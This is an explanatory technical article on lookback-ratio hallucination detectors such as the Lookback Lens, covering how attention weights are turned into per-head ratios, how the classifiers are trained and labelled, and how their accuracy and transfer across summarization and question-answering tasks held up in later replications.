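# Lookback-ratio hallucination detectors and detector-guided decoding

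## What is a contextual hallucination, and what do attention weights record?

A lookback-ratio hallucination detector is a small statistical classifier that uses a language model's attention weights to estimate whether a supplied document supports the text the model has just produced. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, July 2024) introduced the method and tested it on Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. For each attention head (one of the many parallel units that set how much each earlier word counts toward the next one), the detector compares the weight on the document with the weight on the model's own output so far. The detector's score can be used to flag doubtful passages or to steer generation. In detector-guided decoding, the system drafts several continuations and keeps the one with the best score.

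### Errors made with the source at hand

The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses "hallucination" for any output that is factually wrong, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. Chuang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), separates two kinds of failure within that definition. A parametric hallucination is a wrong answer given when the model has only its parameters, the numbers set by training, to draw on. An example is naming the wrong author when a user asks who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and supplies no other text. A contextual hallucination is an output that departs from a source the user has supplied.

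In Chuang's example, a news article reports that a company's revenue fell by 15% in the third quarter of 2023, but the model writes in its summary that revenue grew. The model could have got this right without having memorised anything about the company, because the answer was in its input. Errors like this matter most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for relevant documents and puts them in the prompt for the model to answer from. Finding the right documents does not help if the model's answer doesn't match them.

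A contextual hallucination is a statement in a model's output that the text in its prompt doesn't support, whether or not the statement is true. For example, a restaurant may well take credit cards, but if the listing in the prompt doesn't mention them, a sentence that does counts as hallucinated. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) deliberately adopted this rule in *RAGTruth*, a collection of human-annotated model outputs, and separately tagged text that was unsupported but possibly true. The tag covers 13.5% of the hallucinated passages they found, and between a quarter and somewhat over a third of those in question answering, depending on the model. A sizeable minority of the hallucinations a detector has to catch may therefore be true.

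Niu and colleagues also distinguish text that conflicts with the source from text that adds baseless information, and they grade each as evident or subtle. Turning "takeout: true" into "takeout and delivery" is an evident addition; telling the reader to stir in *cooked* onions when the recipe just lists onions is a subtle one. Additions were much more common than conflicts. Chuang and colleagues introduce contextual hallucinations as cases where the correct facts are in the input and the model still gets them wrong. This description doesn't quite fit additions, since an invented detail often has no correct counterpart in the source. But Chuang and colleagues' labelling instructions treat anything absent from the document as false, so in practice they define a hallucination more broadly, as generated text that the source does not support.

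### Tokens, layers and heads

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the system picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model therefore conditions on the prompt and its own earlier output as one sequence. When it generates the fiftieth word of a summary, its input is the article, the instruction and the forty-nine words it has already produced.

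Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector, or list of numbers, for every token position and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are called hidden states. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model used for most of the original lookback results, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

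Attention is the step that moves information between positions. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". To build a useful vector for "it", the model has to draw on "chicken", several words back. An attention head does this in four steps:

1. From the vector at the current position it computes a query, and from the vector at each position up to and including the current one it computes a key and a value. All three are shorter vectors, and the head has its own learned matrices for producing them.
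2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the key's length (the number of entries in it). This gives one score per position, higher where query and key match better.
3. It converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax.
4. It adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

The weights from step 3 are the attention weights, and they are the only thing a lookback-ratio detector uses. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and then divides each result by the sum of all of them:

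$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights at one position sum to 1 because they share a denominator. For example, if three earlier tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth token arrives, also with a score of 2, the weight on the first token drops from 0.67 to 0.40, although its own score has not changed. Because the total is fixed, more weight on the model's own output means less on the source. The source's total share therefore tends to shrink as an answer grows longer, because the weight is spread over more tokens. The lookback ratio deals with part of this by comparing averages per token instead of totals.

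Each layer has many heads that run in parallel, and they can specialise. One head may put nearly all its weight on the article while another in the same layer puts nearly all its weight on the previous word. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads across its 32 layers, so every generated token comes with 1,024 separate sets of weights.

Saying that a head "attends" to a token means only that the token's weight is large. The weight records what share of the mixture comes from that position, not what the value vector there contains or what later layers do with the result. Above the bottom layer, the vector at each position already contains information from earlier positions, so a head in layer 20 that attends to a word the model has just generated may be picking up information that came from the source a few layers below. A low weight on the source at one head is therefore weak evidence that the source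 no longer affects the computation.

### Choosing words and scoring detectors

The system still needs a rule for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* covers the usual ones. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs differ. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens; in the chapter's four-word example, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the most probable word's probability from 0.44 to 0.59. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding to generate the responses they trained their detector on. Detector-guided decoding needs sampling because it has to choose between different drafts.

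The Lookback Lens is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Chuang and colleagues compared it with two other kinds of detector. The first was a classifier trained in the same way, but on the model's hidden states instead of its attention. The second was an entailment model, a separate text classifier that judges whether one text follows from another and doesn't use the internals of the model that wrote the text. They tested two versions of the entailment model, one that they trained on their own data and an off-the-shelf one from the company Vectara, trained on roughly 731,000 examples.

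Most scores in this literature are AUROC values. Here, AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen supported passage as better supported than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Chance is 50% and a perfect ranking is 100%. AUROC does not depend on any particular cut-off, which is an advantage but also limits its use as a guide to practice. Where hallucinations are rare, a detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

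### The datasets that recur

Four datasets come up repeatedly. CNN/DM (articles from CNN and the Daily Mail) and XSum both consist of news stories to summarize. Natural Questions pairs questions with passages; Chuang and colleagues gave the model three documents per question, placing the one with the answer between two irrelevant ones. RAGTruth covers question answering, news summaries and short write-ups of businesses based on structured data.

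| Dataset | Responses | Models | Who judged them | Judged free of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 1,000 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4o | 49.6% |
| XSum | 1,000 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4o | 49.0% |
| Natural Questions | 2,655 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| RAGTruth | 17,790 | six models of 2023 | human annotators | 56.9% |

For the lookback work, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model) judged each response and marked the hallucinated spans. A span is any stretch of text that gets its own label or score. Chuang and colleagues had people check a sample of these verdicts, and the checkers agreed with 68 of 70 on summaries and, by majority vote, 47 of 50 on questions. This is somewhat reassuring, but the checkers saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, which makes agreement easier, and the figures do not separately measure whether GPT-4o marked the span boundaries correctly.

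The team decided against using an existing dataset, HaluEval. GPT-3.5 wrote its hallucinated examples and people wrote the others, so a classifier could score well by learning to distinguish GPT-3.5's text from human text. The team also thought that attention weights would be more meaningful when the model had generated the text itself than when it was given text from elsewhere. The two reasons seem independent, and both favour naturally occurring errors over manufactured ones.

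RAGTruth also consists of naturally occurring errors, with better labels. Two annotators marked every response, and a third stepped in where they differed considerably. The first two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on the spans, so even careful readers differ somewhat on where an unsupported claim starts and stops. Many later studies avoid this problem by scoring whole responses. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for instance, counts a response as hallucinated if it has at least one marked span. Their results are not comparable with span-level results.

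RAGTruth's models are old, which is a drawback. On the question-answering part, *Evidence Graph Consistency* reports that 4.4% of GPT-4's responses and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's contain hallucinations. OpenAI does not release its models' attention weights, so lookback methods have been limited to the more error-prone models in that range. *LUMINA* (2025) uses a later extension of the test set with responses from Llama-3-8B, which helps a little. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026).

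### The hypothesis, and why attention looked promising

Chuang and colleagues suspected that contextual hallucination is related to how much a model attends to the source relative to its own output. They expected a model to keep attending to a document while reporting its contents, and to rely mostly on the last few words it had generated once it departed from them.

Most earlier detectors read hidden states or other internal activation vectors. This suited their target, errors of memory, where the user supplies no source. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, found in 2023 that a classifier on the hidden states of a 32-layer model worked best near layer 28. When there is a source, the model's use of it leaves a trace in the attention weights, which a detector can measure. Attention weights are also easier to interpret, because each is a share of a known total and is attached to a particular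 word, whereas a single coordinate of a hidden state has no obvious meaning. Chuang and colleagues offered attention as a signal only "insofar as" it gives a measure that people can interpret, and whether it does was already open to question.

Lookback ratios also give a classifier fewer inputs than hidden states do. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 lookback ratios, one per head, compared with 4,096 values in the hidden state of a single layer and more than 100,000 across all layers. A classifier with fewer inputs is less able to fit quirks of its training examples. The share of attention on the source is also a general quantity, so it seemed more likely to mean the same thing in a new task than a direction in hidden-state space.

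In one RAGTruth example, a passage advises having a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30. The model's answer wrongly says the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. Both numbers in the answer appear in the source, so the model may well have been attending closely to the passage, but to the wrong part of it. It is not obvious how a measure of how much attention goes to the source as a whole could detect this kind of mistake, which was a reason for doubt from the start.

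Niu and colleagues also found that hallucinations in summaries and answers cluster toward the end of the response. This is consistent with the drifting explanation, but the end is also where the model has the most of its own text to attend to, whether or not it is hallucinating, so a detector could do fairly well just by tracking position. The 2024 hypothesis is only that attention and hallucination are related. In the 2026 thesis, Chuang attributes the error to the attention mechanism's failure to weight the source properly, which is a causal claim and needs a different kind of evidence.

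## How is a lookback-ratio detector built?

The Lookback Lens computes one number per attention head for each token the model generates, averages those numbers over a stretch of text, and passes the averages to a logistic regression. The logistic regression is the only learned part, and for Llama-2-7B-Chat it has 1,024 coefficients and a constant. The earlier steps are arithmetic on attention weights that the language model already computes. Chuang's thesis uses the same construction as the 2024 paper.

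### One ratio per head

Suppose a prompt is $N$ tokens long, and the model has written $t-1$ tokens of its answer and is about to choose token $t$. Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over those $N+t-1$ tokens. For head $h$ in layer $l$, Chuang and colleagues take the average weight per prompt token, $C$, and the average weight per generated token, $G$:

$$C_t^{l,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i^{l,h}$$

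$$G_t^{l,h} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{N+t-1}a_i^{l,h}$$

Here $a_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that the head gives to the token at position $i$. The lookback ratio is the context average divided by the sum of the two averages:

$$LR_t^{l,h} = \frac{C_t^{l,h}}{C_t^{l,h} + G_t^{l,h}}$$

For example, suppose the source has 100 tokens that together receive 0.6 of a head's attention, and the 10 tokens generated so far receive the other 0.4. The averages are 0.6/100 = 0.006 per source token and 0.4/10 = 0.04 per generated token. The ratio is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.04), or about 0.13. This head puts most of its attention on the source but has a low lookback ratio, because the source has ten times as many tokens as the generated text. If the head spread its attention evenly, each of the 110 tokens would get about 0.009, so the two averages would be equal and the ratio would be 0.5, even though the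 source would receive about 91% of the attention.

Since the weights sum to 1, the ratio depends on only three quantities: the source's total share $s$, the source length $N$, and the number of generated tokens $m = t-1$. Substituting them into the formula gives

$$LR = \frac{s\,m}{s\,m + (1-s)\,N}$$

With the numbers above, the ratio is 6/46, again 0.13. If the split is still 0.6 to 0.4 after 100 generated tokens, the ratio is 60/100, or 0.6. The ratio therefore depends on how many tokens have been generated as well as on how the head divides its attention.

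Dividing by the sum of the averages keeps every ratio between 0 and 1. Dividing one average by the other would produce very large values for any head that puts almost no attention on the generated text, and a few such values could dominate a linear classifier.

"Context" in these formulas means the whole prompt, including the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) and the user's question. A head's attention to the words "summarize this article" therefore counts the same as its attention to the article. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), who point this out in *AggTruth*, suspect that it makes the detector less robust when the prompt changes. Their later detector uses only attention to the supplied passage. In the Natural Questions data, the original detector also counts attention to the two irrelevant documents as looking back.

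The formula is undefined at the first generated token, where $t-1$ is zero and there is no generated text to average over. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026), which uses lookback ratios as a baseline for its own monitor, sets the missing average to 0. Every head then has a ratio of 1 at that token, so its ratios carry no information about support.

### From single tokens to a scored span

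Each step yields one ratio per head, or 1,024 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Chuang and colleagues line them up in a vector, $\mathbf{v}_t$, which lists the ratios of the first layer's heads, then those of the second layer's, and so on to the last. To score a span of $T$ tokens that starts at token $t$, they average the vectors entry by entry:

$$\bar{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{v}_{t+k}$$

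The averaged vector has 1,024 entries whether the span is a two-word name or a paragraph, so one classifier can score spans of any length. But averaging loses information about how the ratios change within the span. A head whose ratio starts high and drops halfway through can have the same average as one whose ratio stays moderate throughout.

The logistic regression, with coefficients $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $b$, turns these averages into a probability:

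$$P(y=1 \mid \bar{\mathbf{v}}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\bar{\mathbf{v}} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Supported spans are labelled 1 and hallucinated spans 0, so a higher score means a span is more likely to be supported. For example, a detector for a model with two heads might have coefficients of 3 and −2 and a constant of 0. A span with average ratios of 0.13 and 0.5 then gets a total of 0.39 − 1.00 = −0.61, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a probability of about 0.35. If the first head's ratio rose to 0.6, the total would be 0.8 and the probability about 0.69. Real detectors also have negative coefficients, so for some heads a *lower* ratio raises the probability that the span is supported.

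Chuang and colleagues fitted the classifier on a CPU with scikit-learn, a Python library. They kept the default settings except for allowing up to 1,000 iterations. The defaults penalize large coefficients, which probably reduces the influence of heads whose ratios vary little. For example, a head whose ratio varies only between 0.02 and 0.04 needs a large coefficient to affect the prediction. Matys and colleagues rescaled every feature to the same range before fitting their classifier. They also balanced the class weights, which keeps a classifier from favouring the more common label.

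### Marked spans and sliding windows

Chuang and colleagues train the classifier on labelled spans, which they cut from the responses in two ways. With *predefined spans*, they follow the boundaries the annotator marked. Each marked hallucination becomes a negative example. The positive examples are the text before the first hallucination in a response, the text after the last one, and any response with no hallucinations. They leave out text between two hallucinations. According to the labels, each span is therefore entirely supported or entirely hallucinated.

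The *sliding window* method takes every run of eight consecutive tokens and uses the marked hallucinations only to label these windows. A window counts as hallucinated if it includes even one marked token.

The two methods produce very different training sets from the same text. Consider a 30-token response in which tokens 12 to 16 are a hallucination:

| | Predefined spans | Eight-token windows |
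|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 | 23 |
| Supported | 2 (tokens 1–11 and 17–30) | 11 |
| Hallucinated | 1 (tokens 12–16) | 12 |

Only five of the 30 tokens are unsupported, but 12 of the 23 windows are labelled hallucinated. In eight of those 12, at least half of the tokens are supported. Neighbouring windows also share seven of their eight tokens, so the 249 windows from a 256-token response provide much less evidence than 249 independent examples would.

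So windows are harder to learn from, and the original detector scores much lower on them than on predefined spans. With predefined spans, someone has already marked where the suspect passage starts and stops, and the detector only has to classify it. Windows are the realistic setting, because nobody has marked the errors in a text that a model is still writing.

Predefined spans may also make the task easier because a classifier could learn partly from a span's length or position instead of whether it is supported. Chuang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mark exact phrases or names, so most hallucinated spans are probably short, while a supported span can be a complete response. A lookback ratio averaged over 200 tokens is much steadier than one averaged over three, and it covers a different part of the answer. Windows of equal size at least remove the difference in length.

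Later work has largely kept the eight-token window and the rule that a window is labeled hallucinated if any of its tokens is. Matys and colleagues use overlapping windows, as in the original. Bar-Shalom and colleagues apply the same rule to non-overlapping groups of eight tokens.

### Training data and labels

Chuang and colleagues trained one classifier on 1,000 CNN/DM summaries and another on 2,655 Natural Questions answers, all generated by Llama-2-7B-Chat. They prompted the model to answer correctly and capped each response at 256 tokens. They limited the context to three documents per question to study hallucination separately from models' difficulty with long inputs. GPT-4o labeled about 500 of the summaries and 850 of the answers as containing a hallucination, which is few for classifiers with 1,024 coefficients each.

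GPT-4o received each response with its source and either a reference summary or a list of accepted answers. It had to explain its reasoning, then decide whether the source alone supported the response and, if not, list the exact unsupported phrases. A response could differ from the reference and still be judged supported. Labelling all 3,655 responses cost about $28.

Three people reviewed each GPT-4o verdict in the human checks. For the 70 summaries, the reviewers were a team member or colleague and two crowd workers, and they rejected the verdict in 9 of 210 judgements. For the 50 answers, all three were crowd workers, and they rejected it in 7 of 150. The 70 summaries came from XSum, which the team used to test detector-guided decoding, so the check did not cover the training summaries, which came from CNN/DM.

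Matys and colleagues used GPT-4o in the same role and had an expert annotate 75 samples. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.7. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance and is 1 when two judges always agree. A score of 0.7 is decent, but the two sets of labels are not interchangeable.

A bigger problem is that hallucination labels seem to depend a good deal on the set-up. Both teams ran Llama-2-7B-Chat with greedy decoding on CNN/DM and had GPT-4o judge the output, but Chuang and colleagues found 49.6% of the summaries free of hallucination, while Matys and colleagues found 74.4%. On Natural Questions, Chuang and colleagues had the higher figure, 67.8% against 54.9%. The teams used different samples and possibly different prompts, so neither necessarily made a mistake. But a detector trained on one team's labels could lose accuracy on the other's simply because the set-ups differ.

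Chuang and colleagues could have avoided the labelling by using the existing HaluEval data, but this would have required teacher forcing, which here means feeding Llama 2 text it had not written and recording the attention at each token. They rejected HaluEval partly because they objected to this. However, they did use teacher forcing to transfer the detector to the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, running that model on text the 7B model had written.

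### Which attention belongs to which token?

To choose token $t$, the model's attention heads compute their weights using the query from the position of token $t-1$. The model then produces the probabilities from which the system picks a token, so the weights are the same whichever token it picks. For example, if an answer so far reads "Revenue fell by", the next token could be "15" or "50". The source may support only one of them, but all 1,024 lookback ratios at this step are identical for both.

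Chuang and colleagues score chunks of candidate text instead of single tokens because a chosen token begins to affect attention only at the following step. Their formula nevertheless gives token $t$ the ratios from the step at which the model chose it. Matys and colleagues object that this describes each token by the features of its predecessor. They take the features of token $t$ from step $t+1$, when the token is part of the input and supplies the query. They hypothesize that features taken this way work best.

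Papers differ on which position's attention weights they use for a token. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) writes the Lookback Lens formula with the weights computed at the token's own position, as in *AggTruth*, but leaves out the weight the token gives to itself. A year later, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, including several from the same team, used the weights from the preceding position, as in the original Lookback Lens.

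The effect of this one-step shift depends on the length of the span. Over an eight-token window, it replaces one of the eight vectors. Since every ratio is between 0 and 1, a head's average can change by at most 1/8. For a single-token hallucination, such as a wrong day of the week, the shift replaces the classifier's entire input. During decoding, the original alignment means that the last token of a chunk never affects the chunk's score, so two candidates that differ only in their final token get the same score, even if that token is the error.

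Either alignment can be justified. The attention at step $t$ influences the choice of token $t$, so it may indicate whether an error was likely, but it cannot distinguish a correct sample from an incorrect one. The attention at step $t+1$ depends on the token chosen, but a monitor that uses it during generation must wait one more step to score the latest token.

### Ratios that run the other way

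Some papers define the ratio upside down. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, put the generated-text average in the numerator:

$$LR' = \frac{G}{C + G}$$

Given the same two averages, this ratio is $1 - LR$. The head in the worked example would have a ratio of 0.87 instead of 0.13, and a *high* value would now suggest hallucination. Binkowski and colleagues interpret it this way, arguing that heavy attention to a few generated tokens raises the ratio and is associated with hallucinated output. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they describe the Lookback Lens as measuring attention to the context.

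The reversal doesn't change a trained classifier's probabilities, because fitting flips the sign of every coefficient and adjusts the constant. It does matter when comparing papers, because a high lookback ratio in one can mean the same as a low lookback ratio in another.

Binkowski and colleagues' formula also divides the attention on generated text by the length of the finished response instead of the number of tokens generated so far. Ten tokens into a 100-token response, the example's 0.4 would become an average of 0.004 instead of 0.04, and the reversed ratio would be 0.4 instead of 0.87. Taken literally, the formula can't be used during generation because the final length isn't known yet.

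The original orientation is more common in later work. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) keeps the context average in the numerator, as do Frasca and colleagues and Bar-Shalom and colleagues. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) uses the name "lookback ratio" for a different quantity, the proportion of a token's attention that goes to all previous tokens. In a model that can attend only to the current token and earlier ones, this equals 1 minus the token's attention to itself. It does not separate attention to the source from attention to the model's own output, so results for it are not evidence about the Lookback Lens.

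## How accurate is the detector, and does it hold up on a new task?

The Lookback Lens has an AUROC of 82 to 85% on a task it wasn't trained on, if someone has already marked where each suspect passage starts and stops. A live system has only eight-token windows, and on those the AUROC is 66%. Chuang and colleagues reported both results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Later teams partly confirmed these findings, but they also found that a detector trained on summaries can do poorly on question answering.

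### The original results

Chuang and colleagues built two detectors, one for Natural Questions and one for CNN/DM. To score each on its own task, they split the data in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. To measure transfer, they ran each detector on the other task without retraining it. All scores in the table and below are AUROC in percent.

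| Detector | Trained on → new task | Predefined spans, own task | Predefined spans, new task | Windows, own task | Windows, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | questions → summaries | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Lookback Lens | summaries → questions | 88.8 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | questions → summaries | 91.4 | 83.6 | 97.3 | 57.7 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | summaries → questions | 83.3 | 84.7 | 95.2 | 58.8 |
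| Entailment model, team's own | questions → summaries | – | 55.1 | – | 53.0 |
| Entailment model, team's own | summaries → questions | – | 71.0 | – | 64.9 |
| Entailment model, Vectara | outside data → summaries | – | 76.6 | – | 57.1 |
| Entailment model, Vectara | outside data → questions | – | 58.6 | – | 61.8 |

On predefined spans, the Lookback Lens and the hidden-state classifier transfer about equally well. The Lookback Lens is 1.7 points ahead when transferring from questions to summaries and 2.7 points behind in the other direction. These gaps are too small to mean much, since every score comes from a single run. The project's README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms (an index of open-source software), lists an expected score of 87.2% where the paper has 88.8%, so differences of a point or two may well be noise.

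On windows, the Lookback Lens has a clearer lead. Chuang and colleagues tried several ways of strengthening the hidden-state classifier, including joining four layers into one input of 16,384 numbers, pooling all 32 layers, and using the output of the attention blocks instead. None of these scored above 60.7% on the new task. (The published window scores for layer 24 are identical in both directions, which may be a copying error, so the table uses layer 28.)

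The comparison with entailment models is closer than it looks. Eight-token windows put these models at a disadvantage, because a fragment from the middle of a sentence often doesn't contain a claim to check. Even so, the team's own entailment model, trained on summaries, scored 64.9% on windows from question answering, about one point below the Lookback Lens.

A score of 66% is also low in absolute terms, since the detector ranks a supported window and a hallucinated one in the wrong order about a third of the time.

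### Overlapping windows in both halves

Moving from predefined spans to windows lowers the Lookback Lens's score by only about four points on its training task, but by 16 to 19 points on a new task. The hidden-state classifier's scores on its training task rise, from 91.4% to 97.3% for questions and from 83.3% to 95.2% for summaries. Many windows mix supported and hallucinated text, which is supposed to make them harder to classify. If that fully explained the drop on the new task, scores on the training task should have fallen much further.

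The likely cause is how Chuang and colleagues split the data. Frasca and colleagues, who worked from the original code and reproduced the original results, report that the random split could put passages from one response in both the training and the evaluation data. A sliding window in the middle of a response overlaps 14 others, and its nearest neighbours share seven of its eight tokens. If windows are randomly divided into two halves, the chance that none of those 14 ends up in the training half is about 1 in 16,384. Neighbouring windows also have nearly identical averaged features and usually the same label, so a classifier can score well by memorizing the training windows.

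A hidden-state classifier has 4,096 inputs and a lookback classifier has 1,024, so the hidden-state classifier can memorize more. This fits the scores on their training windows, which are 97 to 99% for the hidden-state classifier and only 86 to 88% for the Lookback Lens. Chuang and colleagues concluded that hidden states overfit the training task. That seems right, but the overlap kept most of the overfitting from showing in the own-task scores, so the later drop looked like a failure of transfer.

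Frasca and colleagues repeated the test on the same responses and labels, but assigned each response whole to training (60%), choosing settings (20%) or testing (20%). They also scored single tokens instead of windows. The table shows results for the Lookback Lens with a tuned penalty on large coefficients (regularization) and for the best hidden-state layer they tried.

| Detector | Questions, own task | Summaries, own task | Questions → summaries | Summaries → questions |
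|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 71.9 | 74.4 | 68.6 | 62.0 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 73.0 | 71.3 | 63.4 | 63.8 |

With a clean split, own-task scores fall from 95–97% to 71–73% for hidden states, and from about 86% to 72–74% for the Lookback Lens. Part of the drop comes from scoring single tokens, which is noisier than scoring averages over eight tokens. But the drop is much larger for hidden states, as we would expect if memorized neighbours had inflated their scores.

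The new figures also change the conclusion about transfer. On summaries, a lookback detector trained on questions scores 5.8 points below one trained on summaries, while the equivalent loss for a hidden-state detector is 7.9 points. On questions, training on summaries instead lowers the lookback detector's score by 9.9 points and the hidden-state detector's by 9.2. So the Lookback Lens has an advantage only when moving from questions to summaries.

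The original transfer scores don't have the same problem, because the two tasks share no responses. The drop from about 85% on predefined spans to 66% on windows is therefore real, and mixed windows could account for most of it. In the 30-token example from the previous section, at least half the tokens were supported in eight of the 12 windows that counted as hallucinated. If a detector's AUROC were 50% (chance) on those eight and 85% on the other four, a rough calculation puts its overall AUROC at about 62%. Some of the drop may also occur because a predefined span's length and position give a detector clues that windows don't.

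Frasca and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure closer to practical use. It is roughly the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The tuned Lookback Lens scores 34.3% on question answering and 19.7% on summaries. A baseline that uses only the model's token probabilities, and ranks tokens at or near chance, scores 16.2% and 8.2%. The detector therefore does about twice as well as guessing, but on average about two in three of the tokens it flags in question answering are false alarms, as are about four in five in summaries.

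The detector works well on texts longer than those it was trained on. In another test on summaries, Frasca and colleagues trained on sequences of up to about 1,200 tokens (source and response together) and tested on the longest fifth, up to about 2,700 tokens. The Lookback Lens scored 73.9%, compared with 71.6% for the best hidden-state layer. The lookback ratio depends on the length of both the source and the response, so a steep drop in score was plausible.

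### AggTruth, an independent test

In June 2025, Matys and colleagues published AggTruth, a detector that uses only the attention each head gives to the supplied passage. They also ran the Lookback Lens on the same data for comparison, and this is the most informative outside test of the Lookback Lens.

AggTruth reduces a head's attention weights $a_1, \dots, a_C$ on the $C$ passage tokens to a single number. Matys and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

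- *Sum* adds up the weights, which gives the total share of attention on the passage.
- *CosSim* is the average cosine similarity between the head's weights and those of every other head in its layer. The idea is that heads become more alike when the model lacks a clear focus.
- *Entropy* measures how widely the head spreads its attention, with the formula $-\sum_i a_i \log_2 a_i$. A head with all its weight on one token scores 0, and one that divides its weight equally among four tokens scores 2.
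- *JS-Div* measures how far the head's weights are from the average weights $r_i$ of its layer, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{m_i} + r_i \ln\frac{r_i}{m_i}\right)}, \qquad m_i = \frac{a_i + r_i}{2}$$

Entropy and JS-Div need weights that sum to 1, so Matys and colleagues add an entry for all attention outside the passage. They did not rescale the passage weights, because rescaling would erase the difference between a head that gives the passage 5% of its attention and one that gives it 95%.

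Sum is the closest of the four to the lookback ratio, but it responds differently to length. In the earlier example of a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to a 100-token source, Sum stays at 0.6 while the lookback ratio climbs with every generated token. In practice the passage's share of attention tends to shrink as an answer grows, so Matys and colleagues propose an extra input, the passage's share of all the tokens so far. The classifier can use it to account for how much attention the passage would get if the head spread its weight evenly.

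Some attention heads are dropped before training. One method keeps heads whose median value differs most between hallucinated and supported examples. Another adds a column of random numbers to the data and keeps only heads with coefficients larger than the random column's. The remaining methods keep heads that correlate with the labels, or use a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

The team used 1,535 questions from Natural Questions, 896 from HotPotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents), and 1,000 articles each from CNN/DM and XSum. They trained the detector on Natural Questions or CNN/DM and tested it on the other three datasets, using eight-token windows throughout. This let them test a change of dataset separately from a change of task, which the original study could not do with one dataset per task.

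They tested the Lookback Lens in two forms. For one they used the classifiers that Chuang and colleagues had released, and for the other they retrained the detector with the released script on responses to their own prompts. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat are:

| Detector | Trained on | HotPotQA | Natural Questions | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, released | questions | 55.4 | – | 66.6 | 63.5 |
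| Lookback Lens, retrained | questions | 75.2 | – | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | questions | 71.7 | – | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| AggTruth Sum | questions | 72.3 | – | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| Lookback Lens, released | summaries | 50.6 | 50.6 | 72.2 | – |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | summaries | 52.3 | 52.1 | 70.0 | – |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | summaries | 70.7 | 62.8 | 70.0 | – |
| AggTruth Sum | summaries | 72.4 | 66.0 | 70.6 | – |

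Much of the original result holds up. When trained on question answering and tested on summarization, both forms of the Lookback Lens score between 63% and 69%, in line with the published 66.1%, and both beat detectors based on hidden states. On a new dataset for the same task, the Lookback Lens has the study's highest scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 75.2% on HotPotQA after retraining and 72.2% on XSum with the released classifier.

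When the lookback-ratio detector is trained on summaries and tested on question answering, it is close to guessing. It scores 50.6% with the released classifier and about 52% after retraining, compared with the published 66.0%. A detector that uses hidden states does far better on this test, although holding up on a new task was supposed to be the main advantage of lookback ratios.

Frasca and colleagues found a milder form of the same weakness on the original data. Of the three detectors they trained on summaries and tested on questions, the Lookback Lens did worst. In the original results on predefined spans, it also did worse in that direction than a detector based on hidden states. The original window scores are the exception, since there the Lookback Lens transferred equally well in both directions.

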